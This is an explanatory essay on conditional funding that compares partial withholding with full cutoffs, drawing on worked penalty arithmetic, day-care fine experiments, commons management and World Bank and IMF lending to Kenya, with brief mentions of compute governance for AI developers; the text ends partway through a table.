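# Partial withholding or full cutoff: how funding and computing power are tied to compliance

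## Partial and full withholding: the terms and the case for each

Conditionality means making money or access depend on the recipient meeting agreed conditions. Development banks lend to governments that promise reforms, the European Union pays member states that pass agreed laws, and governments license exports of AI chips to buyers who accept security checks. Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Several proposals would make compute or funding depend on the safety practices of frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models.

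When a recipient stops doing what it agreed to do, the funder must decide how much money or access to computing power to withhold. A full cutoff stops all of it, while partial withholding holds back a share scaled to the size of the failure. A full cutoff is the larger penalty, but its effect on the recipient's behaviour also depends on whether the recipient expects the funder to go through with it.

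### The terms, with one clinic as the example

A foundation might give a rural clinic €100,000 a year under a grant agreement that requires it to open six days a week, employ a qualified doctor, publish audited accounts and keep its vaccines cold. The foundation pays in four tranches, or instalments, each released after a review. If the size of an instalment depended on how many targets the clinic had met, it would be a variable tranche. If the foundation also promised €15,000 on the day a new maternity ward opened, the opening would be a milestone, a defined step whose completion triggers a payment.

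In March the clinic starts closing on Fridays and Saturdays. This is a lapse, a failure to meet or keep meeting an agreed condition. The foundation may allow a cure period, perhaps sixty days, for the clinic to restore its old hours before the penalty applies or becomes final. If nothing changes, the foundation can pay 80 instead of 100, which is partial withholding, or pay nothing, which is a full cutoff. A full cutoff may be a suspension, which the foundation lifts once the clinic opens six days a week again, or a termination, which is final. The foundation can also grant a waiver and pay the full 100 despite the lapse. Waivers are often sensible, for example when a nurse falls ill or a road floods, but the clinic learns from each one how the foundation is likely to treat the next lapse.

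"Full" and "partial" describe the share that the funder holds back, but a partial cut can cause a larger eventual loss than a full suspension. If the foundation stops all payments for a month and then pays the arrears, the clinic faces some borrowing and some worry. It loses more if the foundation cuts its funding by 20 per cent and never makes up the difference.

Conditions also differ in when they apply. The foundation may have refused to consider any clinic without a licence, which helped settle who got the grant before any money was paid. The clinic has to keep meeting the condition on opening hours. *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?* (Barder, 2005) draws a related distinction for development aid. Conditions might give governments a reason to reform, steer money towards countries whose policies are already good (aid specialists call this selectivity), or let donors account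 to taxpayers for what they spent. Selectivity relies mostly on conditions that apply before funding starts. Refusing an applicant at that stage is easy, because no staff or half-built ward depends on the money yet. The choice between a partial cut and a full cutoff becomes hard later, when both sides have made commitments based on the funding and stopping it would do damage. Paying in tranches eases the problem somewhat, because each review lets the funder decide on the next payment before making it.

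### Size of the penalty, and the chance of it

The numbers that follow are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let *p* be the probability that an audit detects a lapse, *q* the probability that the funder then carries out its threat, and *L* the amount it withholds. A recipient that breaches expects to lose

*p* × *q* × *L*.

If it cares only about money and weighs risks by their average cost, it complies when this expected loss exceeds what it would save by breaching.

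The clinic receives 100, and the foundation's audits detect a lapse with probability 0.8. Suppose the foundation threatens a full cutoff but imposes it for only one in ten detected lapses. The clinic's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 100, or 8. If the foundation instead threatens a 20 per cent cut and imposes it for nine in ten, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.9 × 20, or 14.4. If the clinic saves 12 by closing two days a week, only the threat of the smaller cut deters it.

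| Threat | Amount withheld | Chance that the funder carries it out | Expected loss | Against a breach that saves 12 | Against a breach that saves 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cutoff | 100 | 0.1 | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| 20 per cent cut | 20 | 0.9 | 14.4 | Deters | Fails |
| Full cutoff, firmer funder | 100 | 0.375 | 30 | Deters | Breaks even |

The result reverses for a more tempting breach. If the clinic could save 30 by doing without a qualified doctor, the 20 per cent cut would fail even if the foundation always carried it out, since 0.8 × 20 is only 16. A full cutoff would work if the foundation carried it out with probability 0.375 or more. A larger partial cut would also work, but a foundation that carried it out nine times in ten would have to withhold about 42. A funder that reliably withholds 20 may not reliably withhold 42, and at some size a partial cut begins to have the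 same credibility problem as a full cutoff.

The result in the example depends on the foundation being far less likely to carry out a full cutoff (one time in ten) than a 20 per cent cut (nine times in ten). If detection is equally likely, the 20 per cent cut is the stronger threat only while the foundation would carry out the full cutoff less than 18 per cent of the time. Such a gap may be realistic, because a threat is credible only if the recipient believes the funder will carry it out despite what the funder would lose, and a funder usually loses a good deal by a full cutoff. Barder, who had worked in the British Treasury, writes that recipients of aid do not believe threats to withdraw it because donors hesitate to hurt the poor, to abandon projects on which they have already spent money, and to punish allies. He saw little willingness among donors over fifty years to be tougher, and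 the loan conditions that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund left unenforced are a large part of that record. A funder can more easily accept the consequences of a 20 per cent cut, since the project can continue and the ally is less offended.

The example favors the partial cut in one respect, because it counts only one year's lost money. If a termination also ended four later years of funding at 100 each, the clinic would stand to lose 500 (ignoring any discount for the future), and the expected loss from a threat carried out one time in ten would rise from 8 to 40. That is enough to deter one year's breach worth 30. But a foundation that is reluctant to stop one year of funding will probably be even more reluctant to stop five, so *q* would likely fall below 0.1.

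Partial cuts also take work to administer. Somebody has to measure the lapse, decide how much to withhold, and defend that amount when the recipient disputes it. Barder mentions that Tanzania once estimated it had to account for 20,000 performance criteria a year to more than 50 donors. A rule that sets a cut for every shortfall needs more of this measurement than a rule with a single threshold.

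### What the recipient still has to lose

Once the foundation has terminated the grant, the clinic has nothing more to lose by neglecting its accounts or switching off the vaccine refrigerator at night. Economists call the extra penalty for each further offence marginal deterrence, and a final cutoff reduces it to zero.

The expected loss from a further breach is already low before the cutoff arrives. Suppose the audits detect each breach independently with probability 0.8. If they find any, the foundation makes a single decision and stops all support one time in ten, which would lose the clinic 100. The expected loss from one breach is then 8. A second breach raises the chance of detection to 0.96 and the expected loss to 9.6, an increase of only 1.6. A third adds 0.32. A clinic that has decided to break one condition therefore has little more to lose by breaking several.

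If the foundation instead withholds 10 for each broken condition, and does so nine times in ten, the clinic faces an expected loss of 7.2 on each of them, however many it has already broken. The clinic therefore always has some incentive to comply, but a weak one. The two closed days save it 12, so they are again worth the penalty. A funder that spreads a fixed sum over many conditions can easily end up with penalties too small to deter any violation.

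A suspension falls between partial withholding and termination. The clinic has lost its income for now but can get it back, and breaking another rule in the meantime could hurt its chances. The argument from marginal deterrence is therefore strongest against terminations and against suspensions that have lasted so long that the recipient no longer expects them to end.

### Penalties for the innocent

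An audit or review can also raise a false alarm, which means it reports a lapse where there was none. Suppose this happens in 5 per cent of periods and the foundation always applies its penalty. A compliant clinic then loses an average of 5 per period under the full cutoff and 1 under the 20 per cent cut.

Part of the partial cut's apparent advantage comes from the assumption that the foundation always acts. With the earlier probabilities, the compliant clinic loses 0.5 under the full cutoff and 0.9 under the partial one. The loss is smaller under the full cutoff because a foundation that rarely punishes guilty recipients also rarely punishes innocent ones. In both designs, an innocent recipient's expected loss is one sixteenth of a guilty one's (0.05 divided by 0.8), so comparing average losses does not favor either penalty.

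Under a full cutoff, the recipient loses everything at once. A clinic can survive a year on 80 per cent of its funding, but it may not survive a year on nothing. If it closes, it will not get its staff back even if the auditors later admit a mistake. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate in each period, a recipient that never breaches still has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten periods. If every alarm leads to termination, that is also its chance of being cut off in that time.

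Game theorists call the extreme version a "grim trigger", under which one deviation ends cooperation for good. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of models of shared resources, contrasts it with penalties that rise with the number of past deviations. When monitoring is noisy, a single false positive under a grim trigger permanently ends cooperation, whereas rising penalties leave room to correct the error and return to stable cooperation.

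Barder describes a milder form of the same problem in aid. Donors withhold money more often for technical reasons, such as overdue accounts, than because a government's policies have become much worse. Programmes stop and start with little connection to the recipient's behaviour, and a finance ministry that cannot predict its income delays reforms that cost money now and bring benefits later. Partial cuts can cause this too, but stopping all the money makes it worse.

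### When a penalty becomes a price

The best-known evidence against small penalties comes from day-care centres in Haifa. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private centres for twenty weeks in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. The other four served as a control group. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

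Late pick-ups in the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre before the fine to about 16 while it applied, with most of the increase in the first few weeks. They did not fall after the fine ended, and averaged about 19 in the last four weeks. The control centres went from 10 to about 9 to about 8 over the same three periods, which Gneezy and Rustichini treat as no change.

"A Fine Is a Price" offers two explanations and says that its data cannot decide between them. In the one based on social norms, parents at first saw the waiting teacher as generous and felt they should not abuse her patience. Once there was a fine, they saw a service with a price and bought as much as they wanted. Lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, so this explanation needs a further norm, that a thing once sold remains a commodity. The paper concedes that needing so many norms to explain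 so few facts is not ideal.

The other explanation, which matters more for funders, is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess how the centre would respond to excessive lateness. It might expel the child. In the formal version of the argument, an owner is either severe and able to exclude a child, or mild and able only to fine. Parents do not know which kind they face, so they limit their lateness to a level that provokes neither response. When an owner introduces a fine, parents conclude that she is mild and that a fine is the worst that can happen. They then come as late as they like, and withdrawing the fine does not restore their uncertainty.

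Applied to the clinic, this is a serious objection to partial withholding. A clinic that half believes the foundation might end the grant may stay open six days a week out of caution. The first deduction of 20 replaces that vague fear with a known loss that the clinic can afford. In the worked example, a small penalty adds 14.4 of expected loss, but it may also remove a larger expected loss that the recipient had imagined.

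In a follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) again used ten centres, six of them with the 10-shekel fine, and this time recorded each family's lateness. The managers agreed to let the economist Ariel Rubinstein telephone them about the study. Lateness rose under the fine and rose further after it ended, and the increase was larger in families that had been late most often before the fine. The effect therefore does not look like an accident of one season. But the fine was tiny, at about 2.70 dollars against a monthly fee of about 380, and less than the price of an hour's babysitting. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves say that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, so the result may not extend to a penalty as large as a fifth of a clinic's income.

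Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, later tried something closer to a graded penalty. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied the town's 32 municipal after-school centres, where the council began to fine late parents in January 2013. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the council could exclude a child as a last resort. Late pick-ups fell by nearly 40 per cent, from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The drop cannot be attributed to the design of the fine alone, because the council had also drawn up the scheme with a working group that included parents, and had justified it by the burden on staff rather than the cost to the town. The study had no random assignment or control group, and lateness was already rare before the fine, at around 0.6 per cent of pick-ups.

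Still, the contrast with Haifa fits the information story fairly well. The parents in Asnières knew that exclusion could follow the fine, so having to pay it did not show them that the town was lenient. A funder can make its later penalties equally clear by writing the whole scale into the agreement at the start: 20 for a first lapse, more for a second, and termination after a third. The recipient then has no reason to assume that the first deduction is the worst it will face, provided it believes the funder would carry out the later steps.

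### Low first penalties in shared pastures and canals

Communities have long used scales of this kind. In *Governing the commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined communities that had managed shared resources for generations: mountain pastures in Switzerland, mountain commons in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. She identified seven principles they had in common, with an eighth for the larger systems. The fifth is graduated sanctions, under which users who break a rule are likely to receive a penalty that depends on the seriousness and context of the offence. Penalties ranged from insignificant fines to banishment, and she was surprised that the first ones were very low.

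She explains that people in these places keep the rules largely by choice, as long as they believe that most others do too. Someone who breaks a rule once, in a bad year, usually still accepts that arrangement. A small fine reminds him of it and shows everyone else that the guards notice violations. A large fine on a person with an unusual problem may leave him resentful and less willing to comply afterwards. Penalties rise for repeat offenders. In the irrigation societies of the northern Philippines, members owed an average of 39 days of unpaid work in 1980 and missed a little over two of them. Most of the societies collected their fines for absence in full, though their by-laws usually also allowed them to expel a member and confiscate his land.

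Ostrom calls the list of principles speculative, and she picked the cases because they had endured. Later work has given the fifth principle mixed support.

In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, van Klingeren and Buskens (2023) found that graduated penalties sustained cooperation in the long term better than strict ones. Participants in their laboratory experiment drew on a shared resource and could penalise one another. In some groups the penalty depended on how often the offender had broken the rule before, while other groups had strict penalties. Some groups chose their type of penalty and others were assigned one. There was partial support for the idea that letting groups choose also helped sustain cooperation.

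The historical record gives less support to graduated sanctions. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) coded the written rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, some of them over several centuries. Graduated sanctions made up 7 per cent in the Dutch records, 1 per cent in the Spanish and none in the English. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no penalty. The graduated penalties that did appear could be quite modern in form. In 1621 the Dutch common of Exel fined a member 6 stuivers for each sheep above his allowance, double that for a second offence, and an amount still to be fixed for a third. De Moor and colleagues conclude that such scales mattered less than Ostrom's list suggests and served mainly to meet immediate threats to the resource. However, their sources contain only formal penalties and so leave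 out informal warnings from neighbours, which may well have been the first step in many places.

Two features of Ostrom's cases limit what a funder can learn from them. First, the people who imposed the penalties were the users themselves, or guards who answered to them, and they knew each user's circumstances, such as whose cow had died that winter. A ministry or a foundation in another country rarely knows that much. Second, her scales of penalties ended in banishment, so they are evidence for small first penalties with a full cutoff in reserve, not for a partial cut that never grows.

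### Lapses that no deduction makes good

Even these communities tolerated rule-breaking only up to a point. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of the commons by cutting trees above the permitted size at night. The inspectors kept silent because they thought the trouble was temporary and the damage bearable. When a severe drought struck another village, Shiwa, a single farmer who broke open a dike could ruin the others, and even the guards were tempted. Instead of relying on small fines, all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency passed. Ostrom, who takes both stories from Margaret McKean's work, concludes that full compliance is essential when one infraction can do enough harm and bring enough private gain.

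The clinic has a condition like that. If it keeps using vaccines that it has let get warm, children go unprotected, and the 20 that the foundation withholds does nothing for them. Putting a price on a breach makes sense when the funder would be roughly content to take the money instead of compliance. That may be true when the clinic closes on Fridays, but it isn't true of spoiled vaccine, and a scale of deductions that includes spoiled vaccine in effect lets the clinic pay to use it.

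A full cutoff does not undo the harm either, but it can take away the means of repeating it, since a clinic without money can't buy more vaccine and a developer without compute can't train more models. This reason for a full cutoff does not depend on deterrence, so it holds even when the recipient no longer cares about penalties. However, a full cutoff also harms the clinic's other patients. The men of Shiwa addressed the same problem with less harm by watching the dike so closely that nobody could break it.

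### Judging a real case

No real funder publishes its *p* and *q*, so anyone comparing actual disputes has to work from what happened. Four questions cover most of what they need to know.

The announced size of a cut can overstate what the recipient loses. Barder notes that when one donor reduces its aid, others often make up the difference, so the recipient may lose nothing.

If a funder has never penalized a recipient, its threat may have been credible enough that nobody broke the terms, or recipients may not have taken it seriously. If recipients kept breaking the terms and the funder kept paying, the threat was empty.

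Compliance after payment matters more than compliance on the day of payment, because a recipient may fix a lapse in the week before a review and let it return once the money has arrived. Enforcing compliance can also do more harm than good. Alsobaya (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, found that allowing players to punish one another consistently raised their contributions to a common pot, but its effect on their earnings ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss, depending on the setting. The experiment did not compare graded penalties with full ones, but its results are a reason to measure welfare as well as compliance.

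The result could have another explanation. Barder reports that Tony Killick, a researcher at the Overseas Development Institute in London, concluded that aid conditions go together with reform only where the government already intended to improve its policies. Barder himself once saw a large donor tie future aid to conditions it knew the recipient had already met, which gave the programme perfect compliance on paper.

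## World Bank and IMF loans: delayed tranches, waivers and stopped programmes

From 1980, the World Bank lent to governments for changing their policies as well as for building roads and dams. These structural adjustment loans carried conditions such as lower tariffs, freer prices and smaller budget deficits. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had attached conditions to its loans for longer, often lent to the same countries at the same time. Both could withhold money from a government that did not reform, but they often paid anyway.

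### How the lenders release the money

The Bank typically paid an adjustment loan in two or three tranches. It released the first when the loan took effect and each later one after a review, formally only if the government had met every requirement attached to that tranche. Unless the Bank granted a waiver, a government that had met nine requirements out of ten had no more right to the money than one that had met none. Kenya's 1982 loan was for $130.9 million, of which $50 million was reserved for the second tranche (O'Brien and Ryan 1999, in *Aid and Reform in Africa*). Withholding that tranche would have left Kenya with most of the loan, but the full $50 million was at stake whether the lapse was small or large.

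Schmitz (2006), in *Conditionality in Development Aid Policy*, reports that the average World Bank adjustment programme had 34 conditions in 1980–82 and 56 in 1987–90. She argues that the longer list made it easier for the Bank to keep lending, because when critics asked about the conditions a government had missed, the Bank could point to all the ones it had met.

The IMF pays out a loan in instalments, each tied to a review, often every three or six months. Before each payment the government has to meet performance criteria, most of them numerical, such as a limit on the central bank's lending or a minimum level of foreign reserves. If it misses one, it needs a waiver from the IMF's Executive Board, which can grant it if the lapse was minor or temporary, or if the government has already corrected it. Without a waiver, the review stays open and the payments stop. The government may restart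 the programme some months later, negotiate a new one, or let it expire.

One missed IMF target could delay more money than the IMF had lent. The World Bank normally wanted the IMF's approval of a country's overall economic policy before releasing adjustment money, and other donors often tied their support to the Bank's programmes.

### Kenya's maize reform

Kenya's National Cereals and Produce Board was for many years the only legal buyer of maize, the country's staple food. It protected its monopoly by restricting private shipments of grain between districts. The board lost so much money that by 1987 its debts equalled 5 per cent of national income. Since the Second World War, seven official commissions had recommended a smaller role for the state in the grain trade. But the board kept large farmers' political support by paying them promptly, while small farmers could wait months for their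 money.

The economist Paul Collier wrote that Kenya obtained World Bank money for the same agricultural reform four times in fifteen years, and reversed the reform each time after receiving the money. This became the standard example of failed conditionality. O'Brien and Ryan give the details of each loan.

| World Bank loan | What Kenya agreed to do | What Kenya did | What the Bank did |
|---|---|---|---|
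| 1980, $55 million | Free the cereals market | Made little progress | Lent again in 1982 |
| 1982, $130.9 million | Review maize marketing and carry out the recommendations | Missed the deadline, later complied "only to the letter", then brought the controls back | Delayed $50 million for nine months, then paid it; made no third loan of this type |
| 1986, $40 million | Restructure the maize board | Did not do it | Lent again for agriculture in 1991 |
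| 1991, $75 million | Let traders move 44 bags without a permit, then 88, and so on | Allowed 44 bags in April 1991, revoked this in July, resumed in early 1992, cancelled by presidential decree in November | Cancelled the second tranche |

Collier's sentence fits the 1982 loan best. Kenya never began a reform after the 1986 loan, so it had none to reverse, and in 1992 the Bank did keep the remaining money. But by then the government had seen the Bank give way for twelve years. The nine-month delay had also been a mild penalty. At an illustrative interest rate of 10 per cent, receiving $50 million nine months late costs a borrower less than $4 million. While the Bank and the United States pressed Kenya to shrink the maize board, other donors were paying for its expansion, and the board's staff tripled between 1980 and 1987.

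Kenya's donors imposed a much larger penalty in November 1991, when they met and suspended all balance-of-payments support because they were unhappy about slow reform and corruption. This support is money for a country's general foreign-currency needs rather than for particular projects. The freeze held up more than $400 million and lasted until mid-1993, or longer for some donors. The donors kept paying for projects, technical advice and emergency relief, so total aid was only partly cut, although many people thought all of it had been frozen.

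The president cancelled the maize reform for the last time a year into this freeze. But after a new agreement in May 1993, Kenya abolished import licensing and the remaining price controls, and within about a year it had freed almost all foreign-exchange transactions. The donors then paid out about half of the frozen money.

It is hard to tell how much of this the freeze achieved. In early 1993 inflation reached an annualised 101 per cent and Kenya fell about $750 million behind on its foreign debts, so the government had to act anyway. But the freeze had worsened the shortage of foreign currency, so the effects of the crisis and the penalty are partly inseparable. O'Brien and Ryan add that Kenyan officials had designed most of the reform agenda themselves (Ryan had been one of those officials). When reform slowed again after 1996, the IMF suspended a new loan after Kenya had drawn only a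 sixth of it, and the Bank cancelled another second tranche. Even so, the government kept prices free and trade open. The reforms that lasted had support from businesses and the finance ministry, whereas freeing the maize trade threatened people the president needed.

### Payment without reform

A larger comparison gives a similar picture to Kenya's. For a study published in 2003, Jakob Svensson collected data on 200 structural adjustment programmes. He compared each government's record on reform with the share of the promised money that the lender paid out during the period when the government should have been reforming. If lenders had acted on their conditions, reformers would have received a larger share. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, reports that he found no correlation, but calls the evidence preliminary.

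The correlation of zero means that a government could not expect to lose money by failing to reform, or to keep it by reforming. Lenders may still have withheld money for reasons unrelated to reform, such as the overdue accounts that Barder mentions, since this would also produce a correlation of zero. An internal World Bank count from 1992 suggests that the Bank usually paid, since it had released nearly all of the loans while borrowers had met about half of their conditions.

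Svensson traces this to the way agencies budget. Headquarters or parliament assigns a sum to a country, and an official decides later whether to pay it. By then the money has no other use, so refusing a bad reformer does nothing for a good one elsewhere. Unspent money may also lead to a smaller budget the next year. At Sida, the Swedish aid agency, many country departments paid out as much as 40 per cent of the year's money in the last two months. Only 2 per cent of the Sida staff interviewed said that promotion depended on how well past projects had performed.

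Officials also face pressure from outside. Ravi Kanbur, who represented the World Bank in Ghana in 1992, recalled that several parties, some of them surprising, urged him to release a tranche with minimal attention to its conditions. Contractors may be waiting for the money, and a borrower that runs out of cash may default on its earlier loans. Donors' reluctance to hurt the poor, which Barder described, creates what economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. A government has less reason to fear that a donor will withhold money if the donor cares more about the country's people.

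### Country desks and central offices

Some of these pressures fall on one part of an organisation, while another part benefits from firmness. *Reputation Concerns in Aid Conditionality* (Berlinschi, 2007) models a donor that deals with two governments in turn, where the second sees how the donor treated the first. Refusing to pay the first government has an immediate downside for the donor, but it may lead the second to conclude that the donor is tough, and to reform.

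This example follows Berlinschi's structure but uses invented numbers. Suppose a donor gains 1 from a reform and loses 0.3 by refusing to pay. There is a 50 per cent chance that a credible threat could move the next government, which is in another country, and the donor values next year's results at 90 per cent of this year's. If refusing now would convince such a government, the donor's expected gain is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. A central office responsible for both countries therefore refuses. A separate country desk pays, because refusing would leave it with the 0.3 loss while a colleague's desk received the 0.45 gain.

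Whether a refusal convinces governments depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a movable government gets 1 if the donor pays it without reform, 0.6 if it reforms and is paid, and nothing if the donor refuses. It reforms only if it thinks the chance that the donor is tough exceeds 40 per cent. If governments start at 50 per cent, even a soft central office will always refuse, to protect that belief. If they start at 20 per cent, constant refusal would not help it, because governments learn nothing from a refusal that soft and tough donors make equally often. In the model, the soft office then refuses 37.5 per cent of the time, which is rare enough for each refusal to raise the belief from 20 per cent to 40, the point at which a government is willing to reform.

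Berlinschi proposes giving the decision to a central office and offering short contracts that the donor might not renew. She does not test the model on data, but the Kenyan freeze fits it reasonably well. The donors who carried out their threat in 1991 had decided together. In 1993 Japan released about $75 million before the group had met to end the freeze, much as a single desk would, and the others criticised it only mildly.

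*On foreign aid effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez, 2021) starts from the Samaritan's dilemma and reaches a different remedy. In its model, the government first chooses how much to reform, and then a donor that cares about poverty chooses how much to give. The donor gives until another dollar would do less good than it costs. If aid does as much good without reform as with it, the donor gives the same amount either way, which is the pattern Svensson found. If reform makes aid more useful, the donor gives reformers somewhat more, though usually too little to bring about the best level of reform.

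The model's solution is a payment rule that ties the amount of aid to the amount of reform, so a shortfall in reform reduces aid but does not stop it altogether. Candel-Sánchez argues that both sides can commit to such a rule more easily than to a harsh one. This is a direct argument for partial withholding, but it rests on the strong assumptions that the donor is benevolent and that each side knows what the other wants.

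### Programmes that stop halfway

Governments completed 14 of 30 IMF programmes between 1974 and 1984, and fewer than half of those 14 kept their original form. The completion rate for IMF programmes was 56 per cent between 1992 and 1998. For World Bank adjustment programmes, it was about two thirds between 1980 and 1995.

A programme can end early without the lender punishing the borrower, so these figures do not necessarily contradict the picture of lenders who always pay. Kenya left IMF credits unused in the 1970s because a coffee boom had improved its finances. In October 1980 the IMF cancelled a loan after Kenya broke its credit ceilings, but agreed to a new one about twice as large the same month. In May 1989 another loan ended ahead of schedule, on the day a larger and cheaper one began. Counting interruptions as penalties therefore overstates how often the IMF enforced its terms.

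Enforcement has also depended on who the borrower was. *Does Conditionality Work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2010) reviews research by the political scientist Randall Stone and others, which found that the IMF punished noncompliance much more lightly in countries that mattered to the United States. Those governments could expect waivers for failures that would have led to suspension elsewhere.

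When the IMF interrupts a loan, the government may lose more than the missing tranche, because other creditors watch what the IMF does. Kenya had always serviced its official debts until the 1990s. It fell behind on them after the freeze, and once lending resumed in 1993 it obtained favourable terms from its official and commercial creditors. But its economy had already been in recession, and the central bank had let the money supply grow by 34 per cent in 1992, against an IMF target of 10 per cent. Such a loss of monetary control would have worried investors and broken the programme's targets even if the IMF had had no influence on markets.

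This selection problem affects every comparison between interrupted and completed programmes, because the countries that miss their targets are mostly those already in trouble. Researchers can control for growth, debt and export prices before the interruption, or compare a country with itself in other years. They can also look for a factor that affects the economy only by changing the chance of an interruption. Stone's findings suggest that ties to the United States might be such a factor, but allies may also receive other help that affects their economies, which would make the comparison invalid.

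Later compliance is just as hard to attribute. Two further IMF loans to Kenya ended early, in January 1982 and January 1983, so the 1980 cancellation had evidently not scared the government into meeting its targets. The government did cut its budget deficit sharply from 1982 to 1984, at the IMF's urging.

### Where conditions have worked

Some governments kept to their agreements. Mauritius completed five IMF programmes and two World Bank programmes in the 1980s. Nicaragua cut its budget deficit from 20 per cent of national income in 1990 to 8 per cent in 1996 after signing agreements with both lenders.

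Data on 68 countries from 1980 to 1999 suggest one reason for the difference. On average, a government's budget balance, excluding foreign grants, did not improve when it received more IMF and World Bank aid relative to national income. In full democracies, however, a large increase in aid (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) went with an eventual improvement of about 5 percentage points of national income, while in autocracies it had no detectable effect. The proposed explanation is that an autocrat can save aid money for a bad year, whereas an elected leader has to spend it as it comes, and so depends more on the next payment and loses more if that tranche is withheld.

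The results held when the analysis compared each country with itself over time, allowed for ties to the United States, France and Britain, and used instrumental variables, a technique for separating the effect of aid from the lenders' choice of whom to aid. But the data record only how much money arrived, not whether a lender had threatened to stop it or what happened after such a threat. They support the idea that conditional money influences some governments more than others, but do not show whether threatening to withhold some of it works better than threatening to withhold all of it.

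The European Union's enlargement is the most successful case Öhler and colleagues discuss. Countries in central and eastern Europe had to adopt a large body of EU law before they could join, and most studies found that they kept complying afterwards. The reward, membership, came at the end, so the EU did not have to take back anything it had already given. Membership was also a far larger reward than a loan tranche. The effect was weaker in Turkey, where membership was distant and doubtful. Budget discipline in Italy, Greece and Portugal also weakened after they joined the monetary union.

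Donors may also influence governments in ways that a count of met conditions does not capture. *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality* accepts that conditions cannot force lasting reform on an unwilling government, but argues that donors can still affect its policies. Kenya's foreign advisers may be an example. Some worked with the finance ministry for decades, and the officials they advised later wrote much of the reform programme.

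### Paying afterwards, and paying in pieces

The lenders responded to this record by changing when they pay and what they pay for. One change was to rely more on prior actions, which are steps a government must take before the lender's board approves a loan or completes a review. The lender then pays for steps already taken, so no official has to decide whether to forgive a broken promise. But the government can still reverse those steps after it is paid. In April 1991 Kenya allowed traders to move 44 bags of maize, and in July it revoked the permission. A loan that treated the April announcement as a prior action would have paid for three months of reform.

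The World Bank also used floating tranches, each released when the government finishes a particular reform, in any order and without a common deadline. Suppose it had divided a $33 million tranche for Kenya into three equal parts, for 44 bags, for 88 bags and for a free market. Kenya would have earned $11 million in April 1991, and the Bank would have kept $22 million. A delay in one reform no longer blocks the money for another, so the lender can more easily keep refusing to pay for the unfinished one. But the government can do the easy reforms, collect the money for them and skip the hard one.

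Since 2012 the Bank has offered Program-for-Results loans, which tie payments to measured results, and some of these payments rise with the size of the result. In another invented example, a loan pays $1 million for each percentage point that private traders add to their share of the maize trade, up to 33 points, so an increase of 12 points earns $12 million. A shortfall reduces the payment automatically, and nobody has to declare the government compliant or in breach. However, both sides must trust the measured figure, and a drought could lower it through no fault of the government.

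Under Svensson's proposal, a donor that now promises 100 to each of five countries would instead promise 500 to the group and divide it according to how well each had performed. Money withheld from one country would go to another, so the agency could punish a lapse and still meet the pressure to spend its budget. If all five had the same bad luck, such as a drought, the donor could still see who had tried by comparing them. GSDRC's *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, a summary of the 2003 study for aid officials, includes the objections that the recipients might collude, the competition could be costly, and managers might resist losing their discretion.

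Lenders' experience in the 1990s had already shown that paying in smaller steps did not solve the problem. Öhler and colleagues describe a move in that decade to "short-leash" lending, with several tranches that depended on progress. Collier and colleagues objected that donors were still trying to buy reforms from governments that did not want to keep them. Collier's group preferred to give aid to governments that had already reformed, an idea that later shaped the American Millennium Challenge grants.

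The IMF has cut back its list of conditions as well. In 2009 it stopped treating structural reforms, such as a new tax law, as formal performance criteria. A government that misses a deadline for one no longer needs a waiver, and the board considers the delay when it reviews the programme. A government still needs a waiver if it misses a numerical target, and the IMF still uses prior actions. In a 2007 report on an earlier round of simplification, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found little sign that shorter lists improved compliance. A 2023 research review published by Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies concluded that economic conditions were rather ineffective at getting governments to adopt structural reforms, and that new donors had made policy conditions less effective by competing with established donors.

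## Budget support and Millennium Challenge grants: reduced tranches, suspensions and terminations

Around 2000, many donors moved from adjustment loans and separate projects towards budget support. Donors pay this money straight into a government's treasury, and the government spends it through its own budget. The money therefore helps to pay for everything the government does, including things the donor's voters would object to. Because the donor has no specific project to inspect, such as a clinic it built, its main means of control is the next payment.

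The European Commission uses a formula to reduce part of its budget support when a government misses its targets. Donors have also stopped, cut or delayed payments after corruption scandals, rigged elections or violent crackdowns, usually without a formula. The United States requires a government to pass a test before offering it a Millennium Challenge grant.

### The Commission's fixed and variable tranches

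The Commission divides each year's payment into a fixed tranche and a variable tranche. Both depend on general conditions: a stable economy (the Commission usually follows the IMF's judgment on this), progress in managing public money, and a strategy for reducing poverty. If the government meets these conditions, the Commission pays the fixed tranche in full. Otherwise, it pays none of it. The variable tranche has a maximum value, and the Commission pays a share based on how many targets the country has met.

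*Budget Support as More Effective Aid?* (Koeberle, Stavreski and Walliser, 2006), a World Bank collection, includes the Commission's account of the scoring. A country scores 1 for meeting a target, 0.5 for progress that falls short of it, and 0 for no significant progress. The Commission's worked example uses figures from real programmes in more than one country.

| Indicator | Baseline | Target | Result | Score |
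|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to first year of primary school (%) | 40.3 | 45 | 45.6 | 1 |
| The same, girls (%) | 34.7 | 38 | 39.2 | 1 |
| Primary enrolment (%) | 43.4 | 48 | 45.8 | 0.5 |
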